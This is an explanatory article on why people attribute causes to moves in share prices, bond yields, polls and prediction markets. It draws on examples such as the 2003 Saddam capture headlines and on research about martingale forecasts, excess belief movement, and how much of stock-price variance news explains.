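# Explaining why markets and forecasts moved, and how the explanations go wrong

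## What does it mean to say the market moved because of something?

People who follow a share price, a betting market, a poll or a forecast want to know why it changed. News agencies give reasons for changes in the main stock indices every trading day, campaign reporters do the same for polls, and forecasters do it for one another's probabilities. A *move* is a change in such a number between two dates. *Post-hoc attribution* is naming the cause of a move after seeing it, usually in the form "the market rose because of X" or "the market thinks X". People act on the reason as well as on the number. For example, a finance minister who believes government bonds fell because investors disliked the budget may rewrite it.

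Nassim Taleb gives a well-known example in *The Black Swan* (2007). In December 2003, after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News ran this headline at 13:01: "U.S. TREASURIES RISE; HUSSEIN CAPTURE MAY NOT CURB TERRORISM". Investors buy Treasuries (US government bonds) for safety, so the idea was presumably that continued fear of terrorism would keep up demand for them. Half an hour later the bonds had fallen, and Bloomberg ran another headline: "U.S. TREASURIES FALL; HUSSEIN CAPTURE BOOSTS ALLURE OF RISKY ASSETS".

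Taleb gives no exact date, but the surrounding facts fit his account. According to an American government transcript, *Coalition Forces Capture Saddam Hussein* (2003), soldiers found him on the evening of Saturday, 13 December, and officials announced the capture in Baghdad on Sunday. By Monday afternoon the news was about a day old. The Star-Bulletin's closing report for that Monday, *Saddam rally fizzles on disappointing retail sales* (2003), says the ten-year Treasury note fell 5/32 of a point, which is $1.56 on a bond with a face value of $1,000. The market did end the day in the direction of the later headline, but the move was so small that it hardly needed a headline.

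The psychologist Daniel Kahneman retold the story in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and concluded that a statement able to explain two contradictory outcomes explains nothing. Taleb's stronger claim, that the capture and the price changes cannot be linked at all, goes too far. One event can push a price up for one reason and down for another, and traders may weigh the two reasons differently at one o'clock and at half past one. But the capture would have explained a rise or a fall in bonds equally well, so it gave nobody grounds to expect the direction they took.

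Reason's *March Madness* (2003) compares a similar pair of explanations from television news about the same war, both by the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw. On 19 December 2002, Brokaw attributed a fall of more than 82 points in the Dow Jones industrial average, an index of 30 large American companies, to the possibility of war with Iraq. On 17 March 2003, he attributed a rise of more than 282 points to the growing likelihood of war with Iraq.

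### Four claims inside one "because"

"The market rose because of X" packs four claims together:

1. The rise was larger than the number's ordinary wobble.
2. It reflected information about the world, and not just the mechanics of buying and selling.
3. The information was X.
4. X means what the speaker takes it to mean, for example that investors now expect faster growth.

An attribution can break at any one of these, even when the others look sound.

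The move behind the Treasury headlines was probably an ordinary fluctuation. Over the whole of that Monday, the yield on the ten-year note, the yearly return to someone buying it at the current price, rose from 4.24% to 4.26%. Less than three weeks later, as CNN/Money's *Bonds tumble, dollar dips* (2004) reported, unexpectedly strong manufacturing figures pushed the same yield from 4.25% to 4.37%, a rise about six times as large, and the price fell by 31/32 of a point. Two days cannot establish a normal range, but they suggest that the capture had little effect on the bond market by the close.

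A large move can also hold little information. In April 2025 the prices of long-dated Treasuries dropped sharply, and one popular story was that China was selling. Payden & Rygel's *US 30-Year SOFR minus 30-year Treasury Bond Yield* (2025), a note by an asset manager, rejected this because China's holdings mostly fall due within five years and short-term Treasuries had risen in price. It argued instead that hedge funds had bet, with borrowed money, on a change in the gap between the yield on 30-year Treasuries and the rate on a matching swap (a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest payments). The gap moved against the funds, they sold their bonds to get out, and the borrowing amplified the fall. Economists call the effect of trading on a price *price impact*. If Payden & Rygel were right, the fall was poor evidence about China. It still held some news, because the funds had been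 counting on a smaller deficit and looser bank rules and got neither.

Even when a move reflects information, somebody has to pick out which information, and most days offer many candidates. The stock commentator Dick Davis, in *The Market Has Its Own Agenda*, imagined one column of good news about a share and another of bad news, with writers choosing whichever suits the day. On the Monday after Saddam's capture, the Dow rose nearly 100 points in the first minutes and closed 19 points down. The Star-Bulletin blamed disappointing sales at the retailer Wal-Mart for eroding the gains. Goto (2003), in *Limited market rally on Saddam capture*, written for the news agency UPI, credited the capture with a 3.2% rise in Tokyo, then wrote that it had pushed American shares lower, and blamed worries about Iraq's future. Neither report tested one cause against the other. The bond sell-off of April 2025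 also drew rival explanations. *What's behind the US Treasury market's roller coaster ride* (2025), from another asset manager, T. Rowe Price, mentions the hedge funds and the foreign sellers but says the real reason was some $2.3 trillion a year of new government debt, which regulators had left bond dealers too little room to absorb.

The same event can be good or bad news, depending on what caused it and on the state of the economy. The economist Scott Sumner (2010), in *Never reason from a price change*, used the example of falling oil prices. If Saudi Arabia is pumping more, cheaper oil is good news for the American economy. If a crisis in Europe is cutting demand across the world, cheaper oil is a symptom of bad news. Sumner therefore advised asking first what caused the price to change. News that people agree on can be just as ambiguous. Boyd, Hu and Jagannathan (2005), in *The Stock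 Market's Reaction to Unemployment News*, found that news of rising unemployment is on average good for share prices when the economy is expanding and bad for them when it is shrinking. The announcement carries information about interest rates, company profits, and the extra return investors want for holding shares, and the weight of each changes with the state of the economy. A reporter who writes that shares rose "because of weak jobs data" may have the right event and still mislead readers about how investors interpreted it.

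### Who moves the number

"The market thinks" turns a number into an opinion. Whether that is fair depends on how the number comes about.

| Number | What it is | Who changes it | How it can change when nobody has learned anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | The latest price at which someone bought a small part of a company | Traders | A big fund sells to raise cash |
| Bond yield | The yearly return to someone who buys the bond now and keeps it | Bond traders, including central banks | Investors who must repay loans sell their bonds |
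| Prediction-market price | The price of a contract that pays a fixed sum if an event happens | Bettors | One large bet meets few other offers |
| Crowd forecast | The average or middle value of many people's estimates | Everyone who submits or revises an estimate | Some forecasters leave and others join |
| One person's forecast | A probability or date that the person states | That person | The person settles on a different definition of the event |
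| Poll average | A combination of recent surveys | Pollsters, and whoever runs the average | A pollster with different methods publishes a survey |

Bond yields confuse newcomers because they rise when bond prices fall. A bond that will pay $104 in a year returns 4% to someone who buys it for $100 and about 5% to someone who buys it for $99. The payment is fixed, so a buyer who pays less now gets a higher return.

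A share has no fixed payment, and its price can change for two reasons. Investors may revise their expectations of the company's future payouts, which economists call *cash-flow news*. Or they may want a higher or lower return for bearing the risk and waiting, which is *discount-rate news*. So a company's shares can fall by a tenth even if nobody's forecast of its profits changes.

Prediction market prices are the closest that markets come to a direct statement of belief. Someone who pays 58 cents for a contract worth a dollar if an event happens will break even over many such bets if the event happens 58% of the time, so 58% is the contract's *implied probability*. In March 2003, Reason noted, bettors on the exchange TradeSports.com put the chance of Saddam losing power at 58% by the end of that month and 94% by the end of June. So most bettors were fairly sure he would lose power but much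 less sure when. Neither figure was necessarily any individual bettor's own estimate.

Anyone who thinks a traded price is wrong can try to profit by trading against it, which pushes the price back. Polls and unpaid forecasts have no such correction. They are also subject to *composition effects*, in which an average changes because different people are in it. If five forecasters say 10% and five say 30%, their average is 20%. If two of those who said 10% drop out, the average rises to 22.5%, though nobody has changed their mind.

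### Surprise, and what would have happened anyway

A price already reflects what people expect. If everyone expects a company to earn $2 a share and it earns $2, buyers have already paid for that profit and have no reason to pay more. Only the *surprise*, the part of the event that people did not expect, gives them one. The asset manager Fidelity's *Understanding the adage, "buy the rumor, sell the news"* explains the maxim this way. The more likely investors thought an event was, the less it moves the price when it happens, and an event that everyone foresaw may not move the price at all, even if it is very important.

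Before New York opened on the Monday after Saddam Hussein's capture, the market commentator Barry Ritholtz (2003) wrote in *An Early Christmas ?* that he expected American shares to gain 1% to 2%. He also wrote that the vast majority of investors had already allowed for Saddam's likely capture or death. The more investors had done so, the smaller the gain should have been.

To credit X with a move, one also needs the *counterfactual*, which is what the number would have done without X. The effect of X is the difference between the actual path and the counterfactual one, but only the actual path is on record. The Star-Bulletin's account of the Dow implies that without the capture the index would have closed even lower, because there would have been no early rally to offset Wal-Mart's news. Goto's account implies that it would have closed higher. Both accounts fit the actual close of 10,022.82.

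Expectations and counterfactuals together explain how a price can fall on good news. On 17 November 2026 the chip maker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and earnings of $2.68 a share. Analysts had forecast $108.73 billion and $2.47, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). The shares were up 2.3% within minutes (Phillips, *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*, 2026). A few days later a German financial site published *Nvidia stürzt trotz außergewöhnlicher Quartalszahlen ab* (2026), whose title means "Nvidia plunges despite exceptional quarterly results". The news-summary site AiSeek put the fall at about 13% in *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), though that figure is less reliable than those Nvidia reported.

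One explanation is that the analysts' forecasts were the wrong benchmark, because Nvidia had now beaten them for six quarters in a row and investors may well have counted on another beat. Another is that the report also contained bad news. The company expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to slip to between 71% and 72%. It had an interim chief executive in place of its co-founder Jensen Huang, and its board had an investigation open. Or something unrelated may have pushed the shares down in the days that followed. "Nvidia fell on record results" is correct about the timing but doesn't show what caused the fall.

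### The case for reading causes from prices

Some causes are easy to identify. DIY Investor's *Markets whipsaw as Trump offers conflicting narratives* (2026) recounts that on 23 March 2026 President Trump posted that the United States was having productive conversations with Iran and would postpone strikes. Shares jumped at once, bonds rose, the dollar weakened, and oil was at one point down by more than a tenth. The moves were too large to be ordinary fluctuations, they came right after the post, and a smaller risk of war in the Gulf should make oil cheaper. Iran soon denied that the talks had taken place, but this does not weaken the attribution, because traders were reacting to what they believed at the time. The rise in bonds is the weakest part of the evidence, because a writer could also have attributed a fall to the post by saying, as Bloomberg did in 2003, that investors no longer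 needed a refuge.

Evidence for a cause can come from repeated moves as well as from a single dramatic one. The working paper *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* followed a TradeSports-style contract that paid out if Saddam lost power, and found that the oil price had moved closely with it, which suggested that war would add about $10 to a barrel. A link that holds over many moves is much harder to invent afterwards than a reason for one. But the meaning of a rise in the contract's price could change. Amihud and Wohl (2003) point out in *Political News and Stock Prices* that once the fighting had begun, a rise in the probability of Saddam's fall was also a sign that the war would end soon. A shift of this kind may partly explain Brokaw's two broadcasts, with investors dreading a war in December and wanting it over by March.

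The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that knowledge of the economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about their own surroundings, and that no central office could collect it. Prices combine this knowledge. If a source of tin fails, or someone finds a new use for the metal, the few people who know about it buy or sell accordingly, the price goes up, and tens of thousands of others start using less tin. On this view, a price can reflect more than any commentator knows, so ignoring it discards evidence.

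But the users of tin in Hayek's example learn only that tin has become scarcer, not whether a mine closed or a new industry opened, and he thought it significant that they had no need to know. So his argument supports asking what a price implies about the future much better than it supports announcing why the price changed. Sumner draws such implications with confidence. "Good economists don't make predictions, they infer market predictions," he told a reader in May 2010, and he inferred from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds that investors expected inflation of barely 1% a year over the next two years. But when the conversation turned to gold, he wrote that even after the fact he could not see what moved its price.

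## How much do prices and probabilities move without a notable cause?

Saying "the market rose because of X" implies that the rise was larger than the market's usual fluctuations, so testing the explanation requires knowing how large those are. Measuring them for a share price takes past data, but for the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a candidate winning an election, simple algebra gives much of the answer. These fluctuations in probability are larger than most people expect.

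### Why a good forecast has no predictable direction

If a forecaster puts a candidate's chance of winning at 30% but is sure she will say 40% tomorrow, she should say 40% today, because she already has the reason that will persuade her. She should also raise her forecast today if she expects it to rise on average. Suppose a poll due tomorrow would move her to 50% if the result is good and 20% if it is bad. For 30% to be right today, the good result must have a one-in-three chance, because a third of 50 plus two-thirds of 20 is 30. If she thinks a good result is more likely than that, her forecast is already too low.

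A *martingale* is a series whose expected next value equals its present value. *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability* (Aldous 2013) gives the example of a gambler's fortune when every bet is fair. No rule about when to stop or how much to stake gives the gambler an expected profit. Prediction-market prices should behave in roughly the same way, because traders who foresaw a rise would buy at once. But Aldous calls this a hypothesis to check against data, since he knows of no satisfactory argument that a crowd of bettors must revise its price as probability theory prescribes.

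The rule applies to forecasts but not necessarily to their inputs, such as polls. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that informed people can sometimes predict which way polls will move. In July 1988, for example, a well-informed political scientist would have expected them to shift toward George H. W. Bush. A good forecast of the November result already included that shift, so the polls could move as expected without changing the forecast. The rule also applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians, so a median date can drift predictably without any error by the forecaster.

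### How much movement to expect

A probability that obeys this rule also has a fixed expected amount of movement before the question resolves. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability written as a fraction. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 30%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero once the answer is known.

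Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. The martingale property is that the expected value of q, written E[q], equals p.

1. The expected squared change is E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p·E[q] + p², which comes to E[q²] − p².
2. The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²], which also comes to E[q²] − p².
3. So on every day the two are equal. Over the life of the question, the falls in uncertainty add up to all the uncertainty there was at the start. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore p(1 − p), with p taken at the start.

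Augenblick and Rabin check this with two coin tosses and a forecast that both will be heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

For a question that starts at 30% and resolves in 100 days, the expected total of the squared daily changes is 0.21, or 0.0021 a day. The square root of 0.0021 is about 0.046, so if news arrives evenly, the forecast typically moves about 4.6 percentage points a day without any notable event. If most of the news comes from one debate or court ruling, the forecast moves less on the other days. The 0.21 is an average over all the ways the 100 days could go, so some good forecasts move much more than that and some much less.

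A tiny shift in the expected vote can move a candidate's chance of winning by several points. Gelman (2024), in *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing*, calculated that if 51.6% of the national vote gave Kamala Harris an even chance of becoming president, 52% would give her about a 60% chance. At that rate, a 4.6-point change in the chance of winning corresponds to about 0.2 points of the vote, or two voters in a thousand. Gelman notes that even a 0.4-point shift is too small for any poll, or any average of polls, to detect. So when a commentator says a speech lowered a candidate's chance of winning by five points, nobody could have measured the corresponding change among voters.

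The expected change also depends on the price and the time left. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, model the expected squared change over the next hour as p(1 − p) divided by the number of hours left. At a price of 50%, that gives a typical hourly change of 5 points with 100 hours left and 25 points with four hours left. They tested the formula on hourly data from 2021 to 2026 from Kalshi, an American exchange. Without being fitted to the data, it gave better ranges for the next hour's price than standard financial models that use only past price changes. As the formula implies, changes were largest near 50 cents and rose sharply in the final hours. More than a day before the end, though, changes were roughly the same size regardless of the time left, whereas the formula predicts smaller changes when more time is left.

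### Do real forecasts move too much?

Augenblick and Rabin's test divides total movement across many forecasts by the total fall in uncertainty. The ratio should be close to 1, and a ratio well above 1 means *excess movement*. The test doesn't require judging what any piece of news should have meant. It detects a predictable return toward 50%, as when a forecaster says 75% and the next forecast is lower on average. Forecasts follow this pattern when people overreact to news or forget what they knew before. Underreacting, or clinging to a first impression, tends to push the ratio below 1.

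In the 2019 working paper of the same title, they applied the test to three sets of data.

| Whose probabilities | Size of the data | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events | 1.20 |
| The baseball site Fangraphs, whose algorithm updates after each play, 2006–2010 | 926,083 forecasts on 11,753 games | 0.93 |
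| Prices during sports matches on the betting exchange Betfair, 2006–2014 | 7.4 million prices on 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much, and the same people tended to keep overdoing it. Among those who forecast often, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second. They had some excuse, since the organisers paid them for taking part and not for being right. In the 100-day example, the 20% excess raises the typical daily change only from 4.6 points to 5.0, so perfect forecasters would have moved almost as much.

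The Fangraphs algorithm's probabilities moved slightly too little, perhaps because it relied on how teams in similar positions had fared over the previous ten years. Excess movement on Betfair fell to about 1% when Augenblick and Rabin dropped trades smaller than a hundredth of the average size. Prices in political markets, by contrast, may move too little. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. On average, such prices have to move away from 50% before the question resolves, so their direction is predictable.

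A forecaster with a mistaken picture of the world will pass the test if they update on it consistently. The test also shows little when applied to a single path. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman, Abigail, whose probability of a Republican president goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. Her three changes, squared and added, already come to 0.21 of an expected 0.23, and she is less certain than when she began. She could still be updating correctly, because an average of 0.23 requires some paths to go well over. For a forecast that starts at 50%, with an expected total of 0.25, Augenblick and Rabin can prove only that totals above about 2.07 would arise less than 5% of the time, though they suspect the true limit is nearer 1.3. Fifty separate swings of 20 points would total 2, which is still below the proven threshold.

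Taleb (2017), in *Election Predictions as Martingales*, argued that the 2016 election forecasts of the American site FiveThirtyEight fluctuated too much. He held that a forecaster should treat a probability as a price at which he would both buy and sell, and that others can profit by trading against him if his revisions are not those of a martingale. A reply, *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (2019), argues that any consistently updated probabilities are martingales, and that the fluctuations need not be errors if the forecasters allowed for as much future movement in opinion as the polls had shown so far.

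Both sides accept the martingale property. They differ over how much opinion might still change, because a forecaster who allows for large swings should stay nearer 50% until late in the campaign. Examining how a model works can help settle that, whereas the size of the swings in one campaign can't. Gelman and colleagues examined the 2020 forecasts of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* and did not expect either to be a martingale. *The Economist*'s model, for example, used current economic conditions without allowing for change before November. Gelman and colleagues expected that allowing for such change would have made the model less confident of a Biden victory in the early months.

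### Movement that carries no information

Every change discussed so far has reflected some news, however slight. Recorded prices and forecasts also move for reasons unrelated to the event.

Some recorded price movement is *bid-ask bounce*. At any moment a market has a best offer to buy and a slightly higher best offer to sell. If these stand at 56 and 58 cents, the price of the latest trade flips between the two as sellers and buyers arrive, even though neither offer has changed. If they arrive at random, a thousand trades add about 0.2 to the sum of squared price changes, almost as much as the total expected over the life of a question that starts at 30%. For this reason, Xi and colleagues used the midpoint between the two offers, and Augenblick and Rabin kept only the first Betfair trade in each minute.

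In a thinly traded market, the latest trade may also be hours old, so a slow change can look like a sudden jump when the next trade happens. The midpoint is less reliable near 0 and 100 cents, where there may be few offers on one side. Xi and colleagues found that it kept changing there even when little trading took place.

Random error also moves forecasts that nobody trades. Augenblick and Rabin show that random error in each reported probability adds twice its variance to every squared change. An error of 3 points a day, which a model could easily pick up from a few odd polls, adds 0.0018 a day to the 0.0021 in the 100-day example, nearly doubling the movement. Rounding can also exaggerate small changes. If a forecaster reports in steps of five points, a change from 32.4% to 32.6% becomes a jump from 30% to 35%. In one of their simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% left total movement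 almost unchanged, while rounding to the nearest 10% added 9%. With other settings, the effect changed in size and sometimes in direction.

A single order can move a price even when the person who placed it knows nothing. Xi and colleagues use a model by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom in which a dealer quotes prices to everyone and cannot tell who is well informed. Suppose one trader in ten knows whether the answer is "yes" or "no" and the rest buy or sell at random. If the price is 50%, a purchase is weak evidence for "yes", because 55% of orders are purchases when the answer is yes and only 45% when it is no. The dealer therefore raises the price to 55% after one purchase, or cuts it to 45% after one sale. He is right to do so, even though nine times in ten the trader knew nothing. In a real market, a larger bet moves the price further when fewer other offers are close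 to the current price.

### Trends and turning points in random series

Random changes do not look random to most people. For example, a forecast could start at 50% and move once a day according to the first hundred decimals of pi, rising 3 points for an odd digit and falling 3 for an even one. For 41 days it stays between 50% and 71%, ending at 59%. Then it rises eight days in a row, to 83%. It stays between 74% and 83% for almost three weeks, falls ten days in a row from 80% to 50%, drops as low as 35%, and finishes at 44%. If this were a candidate's chance of winning, reporters would write about the surge, the plateau and the collapse, and they would find events around days 42 and 69 to explain the changes.

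Ten moves in a row in the same direction are a little unusual by chance. A streak that long appears in about one in twelve series of a hundred fair coin tosses, but a streak of six or more appears in about four in five. The highest point of a random series also tends to fall near one end. In a long random walk, the peak comes in the first or last tenth of the period about 41% of the time, about twice as often as it would if every date were equally likely. Many random series therefore look like a long slide from an early high or a climb to a late one.

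Forecasts also commonly rise high for events that never happen. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*. A good forecast that starts at p and moves in small steps will at some point reach a higher level x with probability p/x. From 30%, it reaches 50% in 60% of cases, and in half of those the event still doesn't happen. So of every 100 events that start at 30%, 70 never happen, and the forecast reaches 50% at some point for 30 of those 70, or 43%. By the same formula, it reaches 80% for 11% of the events that never happen.

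If forecasts are good and neither team starts above 90%, the eventual loser reaches a 90% chance of winning in one game out of nine. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared this kind of benchmark with the live probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published from 2018 to 2024. They counted games in which the loser's chance of winning peaked at a level that good forecasts would produce at most 10% of the time. This happened in 8.6% of 1,832 American football games, which is consistent with good forecasting, but in 13.1% of 8,261 professional basketball games, which is too often. The basketball model may have changed its estimates too much after each run of points, or the published series may contain errors. Either way, some comebacks that reporters described as astonishing looked that way because the published probabilities were wrong.

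Aldous applies the same reasoning to elections with many candidates. Suppose every candidate starts below 20 cents, and you buy a contract on each one when its price first reaches 20 cents. Exactly one contract pays a dollar, because the eventual winner must pass 20 cents on the way to a dollar. If prices are fair, the expected total cost is also a dollar, so on average five candidates reach 20% and four of them lose. In the race for the 2012 Republican nomination, Newt Gingrich, Rick Perry, Michele Bachmann and others rose and fell in turn, and commentators put this down to a mood of "anyone but Romney". Aldous argues that one should check whether the number of rises and falls was unusual before trying to explain it.

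### What a steady drift implies

When one forecaster's revisions keep going the same way across many questions, something is wrong. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests found that a revision tended to go in the same direction as the one before it. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters took in shocks slowly, as if they disliked making large, sudden changes. Slow revisions mislead anyone who explains them by the day's events, because a forecaster who cuts his growth forecast in June may be responding to news from March.

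A single series that drifts steadily is much weaker evidence. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win the election unless he commits a gaffe. Suppose the chance of a gaffe is the same every day and he has an even chance of lasting 100 days without one. A perfect forecaster starts at 50%, then reaches 71% after 50 days without a gaffe and 93% after 90. In the half of campaigns with no gaffe, she raises her forecast every day by less than one point, and her total movement is about a hundredth of the expected 0.25. In the other half, the forecast climbs for a while and then falls to zero in one day, which brings the average movement up to 0.25. Many real questions have a similar pattern. For example, the probability that two countries will sign a treaty by December falls a little each week because nothing has happened.

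The drift becomes suspicious only when sudden reversals are missing across many such questions. Out of twenty independent politicians in this position, about ten should fall. If all twenty forecasts climb smoothly to 100%, they started too low. Detecting such a bias can take a lot of data when nobody knows how the news arrives. Under Augenblick and Rabin's general limits, total movement for 200 questions that start at 50% should average 50 and lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. For 20 questions, the same method gives no lower limit.

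These limits exist because the probability of a yes-or-no outcome must end at 0 or 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that forecasts of a quantity with no known range have no such limit. Whatever the swings in the expected value, there are possible circumstances in which a rational forecaster would very probably have produced exactly those swings. A share price is closer to this kind of forecast because it never resolves and has no ceiling. Investors' uncertainty also can't be read from the price alone, so analysts have to estimate the price's ordinary movement from past prices and compare that with the news.

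## How much of the movement in stock prices does news explain?

Economists who compare share prices with the news usually measure movement by the *variance* of price changes, which is their average squared distance from the mean. *R-squared* is the share of that variance that other quantities account for. If only news moved prices, and a researcher could record all of it and knew what it meant for each company, R-squared would be 100%.

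Squaring gives the largest moves great weight in the variance, so explaining most of the variance requires explaining the biggest days. On 19 October 1987 the Standard & Poor's (S&P) index of large American companies fell 20.47%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is a rough guide to the size of a normal daily change. For the index between 1941 and 1987 it was 0.82%. That one day added as much to the total of squared changes as about 620 normal days, or two and a half years of trading.

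### The market as a whole

Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988), in *What Moves Stock Prices?*, measured how much of the American market's movement economic news could explain. They took monthly returns on New York shares from 1926 to 1985 and seven monthly series: dividends, industrial production, the money supply, long-term and short-term interest rates, inflation, and the volatility of the market itself. Because investors should react only to surprises, they predicted each series from the past values of all seven and treated the prediction errors as the news. Together the errors explained about 19% of the variance in returns, or about 15% when the data started in 1946. Most of the effects were in the expected direction; for example, industrial production 1% above the prediction went with share prices about 0.4% higher.

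Investors know far more than the past values of seven series, and may learn in March about something that appears in the April statistics. Cutler and colleagues therefore also related returns to the series' past and present values together with their values over the next two months. R-squared rose to between 29% and 39%. This may still be too low, because it leaves out news about the more distant future, or too high, because a fall in share prices can itself reduce output a month or two later. They concluded that it is hard to explain more than a third of the variance with economic news.

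Wars and elections could account for some of the rest, so the researchers also examined 49 political and military events between 1941 and 1987. The *New York Times* had made each its lead story and reported that it affected the market, which tilts the sample toward events that moved prices. The average move on these days was 1.46%, against 0.56% on all days. The market fell 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, but it moved only 0.11% when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and 0.02% after the killing of American marines in Lebanon. The squared moves for all 49 events add up to about half the squared move on 19 October 1987.

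Cutler and colleagues then looked up the newspaper's account of each of the 50 largest daily moves since 1946. Some had an obvious cause, such as the outbreak of the Korean War. But on 3 September 1946 the index fell 6.73% and the paper reported "no basic reason" for it. For most of the other days the paper gave reasons, such as profit-taking or worry about the dollar, that Cutler and colleagues thought too slight to justify so large a change in the value of American business. They wrote that nobody can refute the possibility that investors had reacted to news researchers missed, but that news so important should have left traces in the statistics or the press.

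The economist Bradford Cornell repeated the exercise for 1988 to 2012, according to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*. He found a few clear causes, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bank rescues of 13 October 2008. For the other moves, he could not see how the day's news could have changed the value of the whole market by 5% to 10%. Fourteen of the 50 moves fell on pairs of consecutive days, and in all but one pair the moves went in opposite directions. A 7% fall makes sense if investors expect lower company profits for years to come, but it would be odd for them to raise those expectations again the next morning. In a banking crisis the prospects of a rescue can change from day to day, so some of these reversals may have been reasonable.

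### Single companies

Individual companies should be easier to study, because a researcher can look up what each one announced. Richard Roll tried this in a presidential address to the American Finance Association, published as *R^2* (1988). He found that economy-wide influences and the movements of other shares in the same industry accounted for only about 35% of the variance in large companies' monthly price changes and 20% in daily ones. The rest was specific to each company. Roll then removed the days around news reports, but R-squared, the fraction of variance these factors account for, hardly rose. If company news had caused the company-specific movement, R-squared should have risen a lot, because a share would mostly follow the market on days without news.

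Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2012), in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, argued that Roll's result came from counting irrelevant stories as news. They used a program that searched the text of each story for events such as a merger, a lawsuit, a new product or an analyst's recommendation. The program recognised an event in only about half of the 1.9 million Dow Jones newswire stories about S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2009. On days when a company had only stories without a recognised event, its shares behaved much as they did on days with no story.

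On days with a recognised event, R-squared was 16%, against 33% on days with no news. R-squared here measures how closely a share follows the market, so the lower figure on news days supports news as a cause. If the market contributes one unit of variance to a share every day, an R-squared of 33% implies a total of about three units, two of them from the company. An R-squared of 16% implies a total of a little over six, more than five of them from the company. On that assumption, company-specific variance was about two and a half times as large on news days. This fits the study's finding that total variance was 120% higher on those days.

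Boudoukh and colleagues also found that extreme moves on days without news tended to reverse, while those on days with recognised news tended to continue slightly. This is good evidence that their program had separated two kinds of days. But by the calculation above, days with no news still have two units of company-specific movement, twice the market's contribution.

A change in the law may explain part of the difference from Roll's result. Until 2000, American companies could tell favoured analysts and investors things they had not told the public. Kitchens, Parham and Yung (2024), in *Is news really news?*, argue that trading by these analysts and investors moved prices on days without a public announcement, so Roll's days with and without news looked alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because Boudoukh and colleagues reproduced Roll's result in data from after 2000 when they used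 the stories their program had not recognised.

Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues later found, in *Information, Trading, and Volatility* (2019), that public news accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. Companies tend to publish their biggest surprises when the exchange is closed. During trading hours, prices move a great deal with little public news.

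### Minute by minute

Precise timestamps let researchers check whether news came just before a sudden price move. *Stock price jumps* (Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues, 2008) counted a jump whenever a share's price changed in one minute by more than four times its average one-minute change over a two-hour period. It found 177,674 jumps in about 160 American shares over 149 days, or seven to eight per share per day. The Dow Jones newswire carried 6,443 relevant stories about those companies during trading hours in the same period, so there were more than 27 jumps for every story. Most stories also had no visible effect, since a jump was only about twice as likely as usual in the two minutes after a story.

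A share might also jump on news that doesn't name the company, such as a change in interest rates, so Joulin and colleagues treated every minute in which at least a tenth of the shares jumped together as if it contained market-wide news. Those minutes accounted for 13% of all jumps, and adding sector-wide jumps raised this to 21%. They also found that the largest single trades coincided with the largest price changes no more often than by chance. The researchers guessed that jumps happen when offers run short. At any moment, the visible offers on the exchange to buy and sell a share total perhaps one part in ten thousand of the company's value, or even one in a hundred thousand. Traders withdraw these offers at the first sign of uncertainty, and then a modest order can move the price a long way.

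*Riding Wavelets* (2024) later used a similar method and found that only about 4.3% of jumps occurred within three minutes of a news item. The paper also describes how this method can miss relevant news. If the oil producers' group OPEC makes an announcement, oil prices move and many shares follow, but those companies' news feeds may show nothing.

Price jumps that happen seven times a day are hardly shocks. Bigger jumps are more likely to follow news, but *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) estimates that a jump would have to be about 60 times the usual size before news became the more likely cause. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. By contrast, *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tended to come shortly after information arrived.

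The definition of a jump accounts for some of this disagreement. The St. Louis Fed's *What Causes "Jumps" in Stock Prices?* (2025) counted only 638 jumps in a fund that tracks the Dow Jones index between January 2007 and April 2020, or about 12 a quarter. Decisions by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, were the best predictor. Of 114 announcements by its rate-setting committee, 66 came with at least one jump within half an hour. Monthly manufacturing reports were the best predictor outside the Fed, but only 12 of 159 came with a jump. About a third of all jumps were close to one of the nine kinds of announcement with the most jumps, and many of the others had no known cause.

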